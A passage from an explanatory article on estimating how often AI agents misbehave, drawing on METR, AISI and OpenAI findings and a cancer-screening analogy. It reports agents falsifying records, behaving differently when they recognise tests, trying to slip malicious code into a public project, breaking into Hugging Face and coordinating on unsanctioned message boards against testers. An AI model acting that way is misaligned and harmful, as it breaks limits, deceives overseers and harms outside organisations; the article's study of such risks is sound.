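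Falsified records also make every other count less certain, because investigators rely on them. The cases METR found were small trials, but it could not rule out having missed larger ones. The transcripts were so long that METR had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, the kind of system it was investigating, which it calls "often-unreliable". Measuring a failure rate at this scale is also expensive. In six days METR used roughly $400,000 worth of free computing credits from OpenAI.

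### From a test rate to a deployment rate

AISI and OpenAI both chose unusually difficult tasks, not runs that represent ordinary use. Suppose, for example, that an agent misbehaves in 20 percent of impossible tasks and 0.01 percent of ordinary ones. If half the tasks in a test are impossible, the agent misbehaves in about 10 percent of the test. If only one task in 10,000 is impossible in normal use, it misbehaves in about 0.012 percent of tasks, so the test rate is more than 800 times the rate in normal use.

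Even at that low rate, a company running a million such tasks a day would have about 120 failures daily. To estimate its total across all tasks, the company would need to know how agents behave in each kind of task and how often users set each kind. The AISI result provides some information about agents' behavior in one unusual kind of task, but none about how often users set each kind.

A test can also make a model look safer than it is. Outside the test, attackers may spend months looking for a weakness, and an agent may meet situations that no tester thought of. Some models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. AISI could not establish how far its agents believed they were acting in a fictional exercise. Agents that believed this might have been more careful if they had known that real people were involved, but an agent that mistakes the real world for an exercise could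 do the same harm in ordinary use.

AISI found no clear indication of similar activity outside testing, but says it cannot yet estimate how likely the behaviour is elsewhere. The finding is encouraging for people who use the public versions of these models, which have safeguards that AISI had switched off. But OpenAI's agents broke into a real company during a test, so an estimate of total risk has to include agents that developers run internally as well as those they sell.

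### Abnormal cells or a cancer?

None of these incidents is equivalent to a cancer. In the most serious AISI case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and a human maintainer rejected it. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the first alert, and its investigation found no evidence that they caused real-world harm.

The attack on Hugging Face was closer to cancer. The agents entered another organisation's systems, which resembles invasion, and more agents joined over several days. But the group grew because agents that OpenAI had launched found the message board, not because agents multiplied as tumour cells do. Many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, and Hugging Face cut off the rest the next day.

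Some of the agents also ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks but would give the other agents useful information. Cancer cells do not behave this way. The behavior looks more like the restraint of an ordinary body cell, except that the group the agents were helping was working against the people who ran the test. A failure can therefore involve a great deal of cooperation, and a measure that counted only selfish agents would miss it.

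The behaviour outlasted the attack, which makes it more worrying. OpenAI reports that agents had used unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The same group of agents may not have persisted throughout, since new agents could have started doing the same thing. But if training rewards the behaviour, later models could acquire it without any contact with earlier ones.

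The abnormal cells that doctors find in cervical screening are a closer medical comparison. They are a reason to act, but counting them as cancers would greatly exaggerate the cancer rate. Doctors have followed large numbers of patients, so they can estimate how many mild abnormalities disappear and how many progress. AISI and OpenAI rightly tried to stop these incidents once they found them, so we cannot tell from these cases how often such behaviour would progress to something that people could no longer stop.
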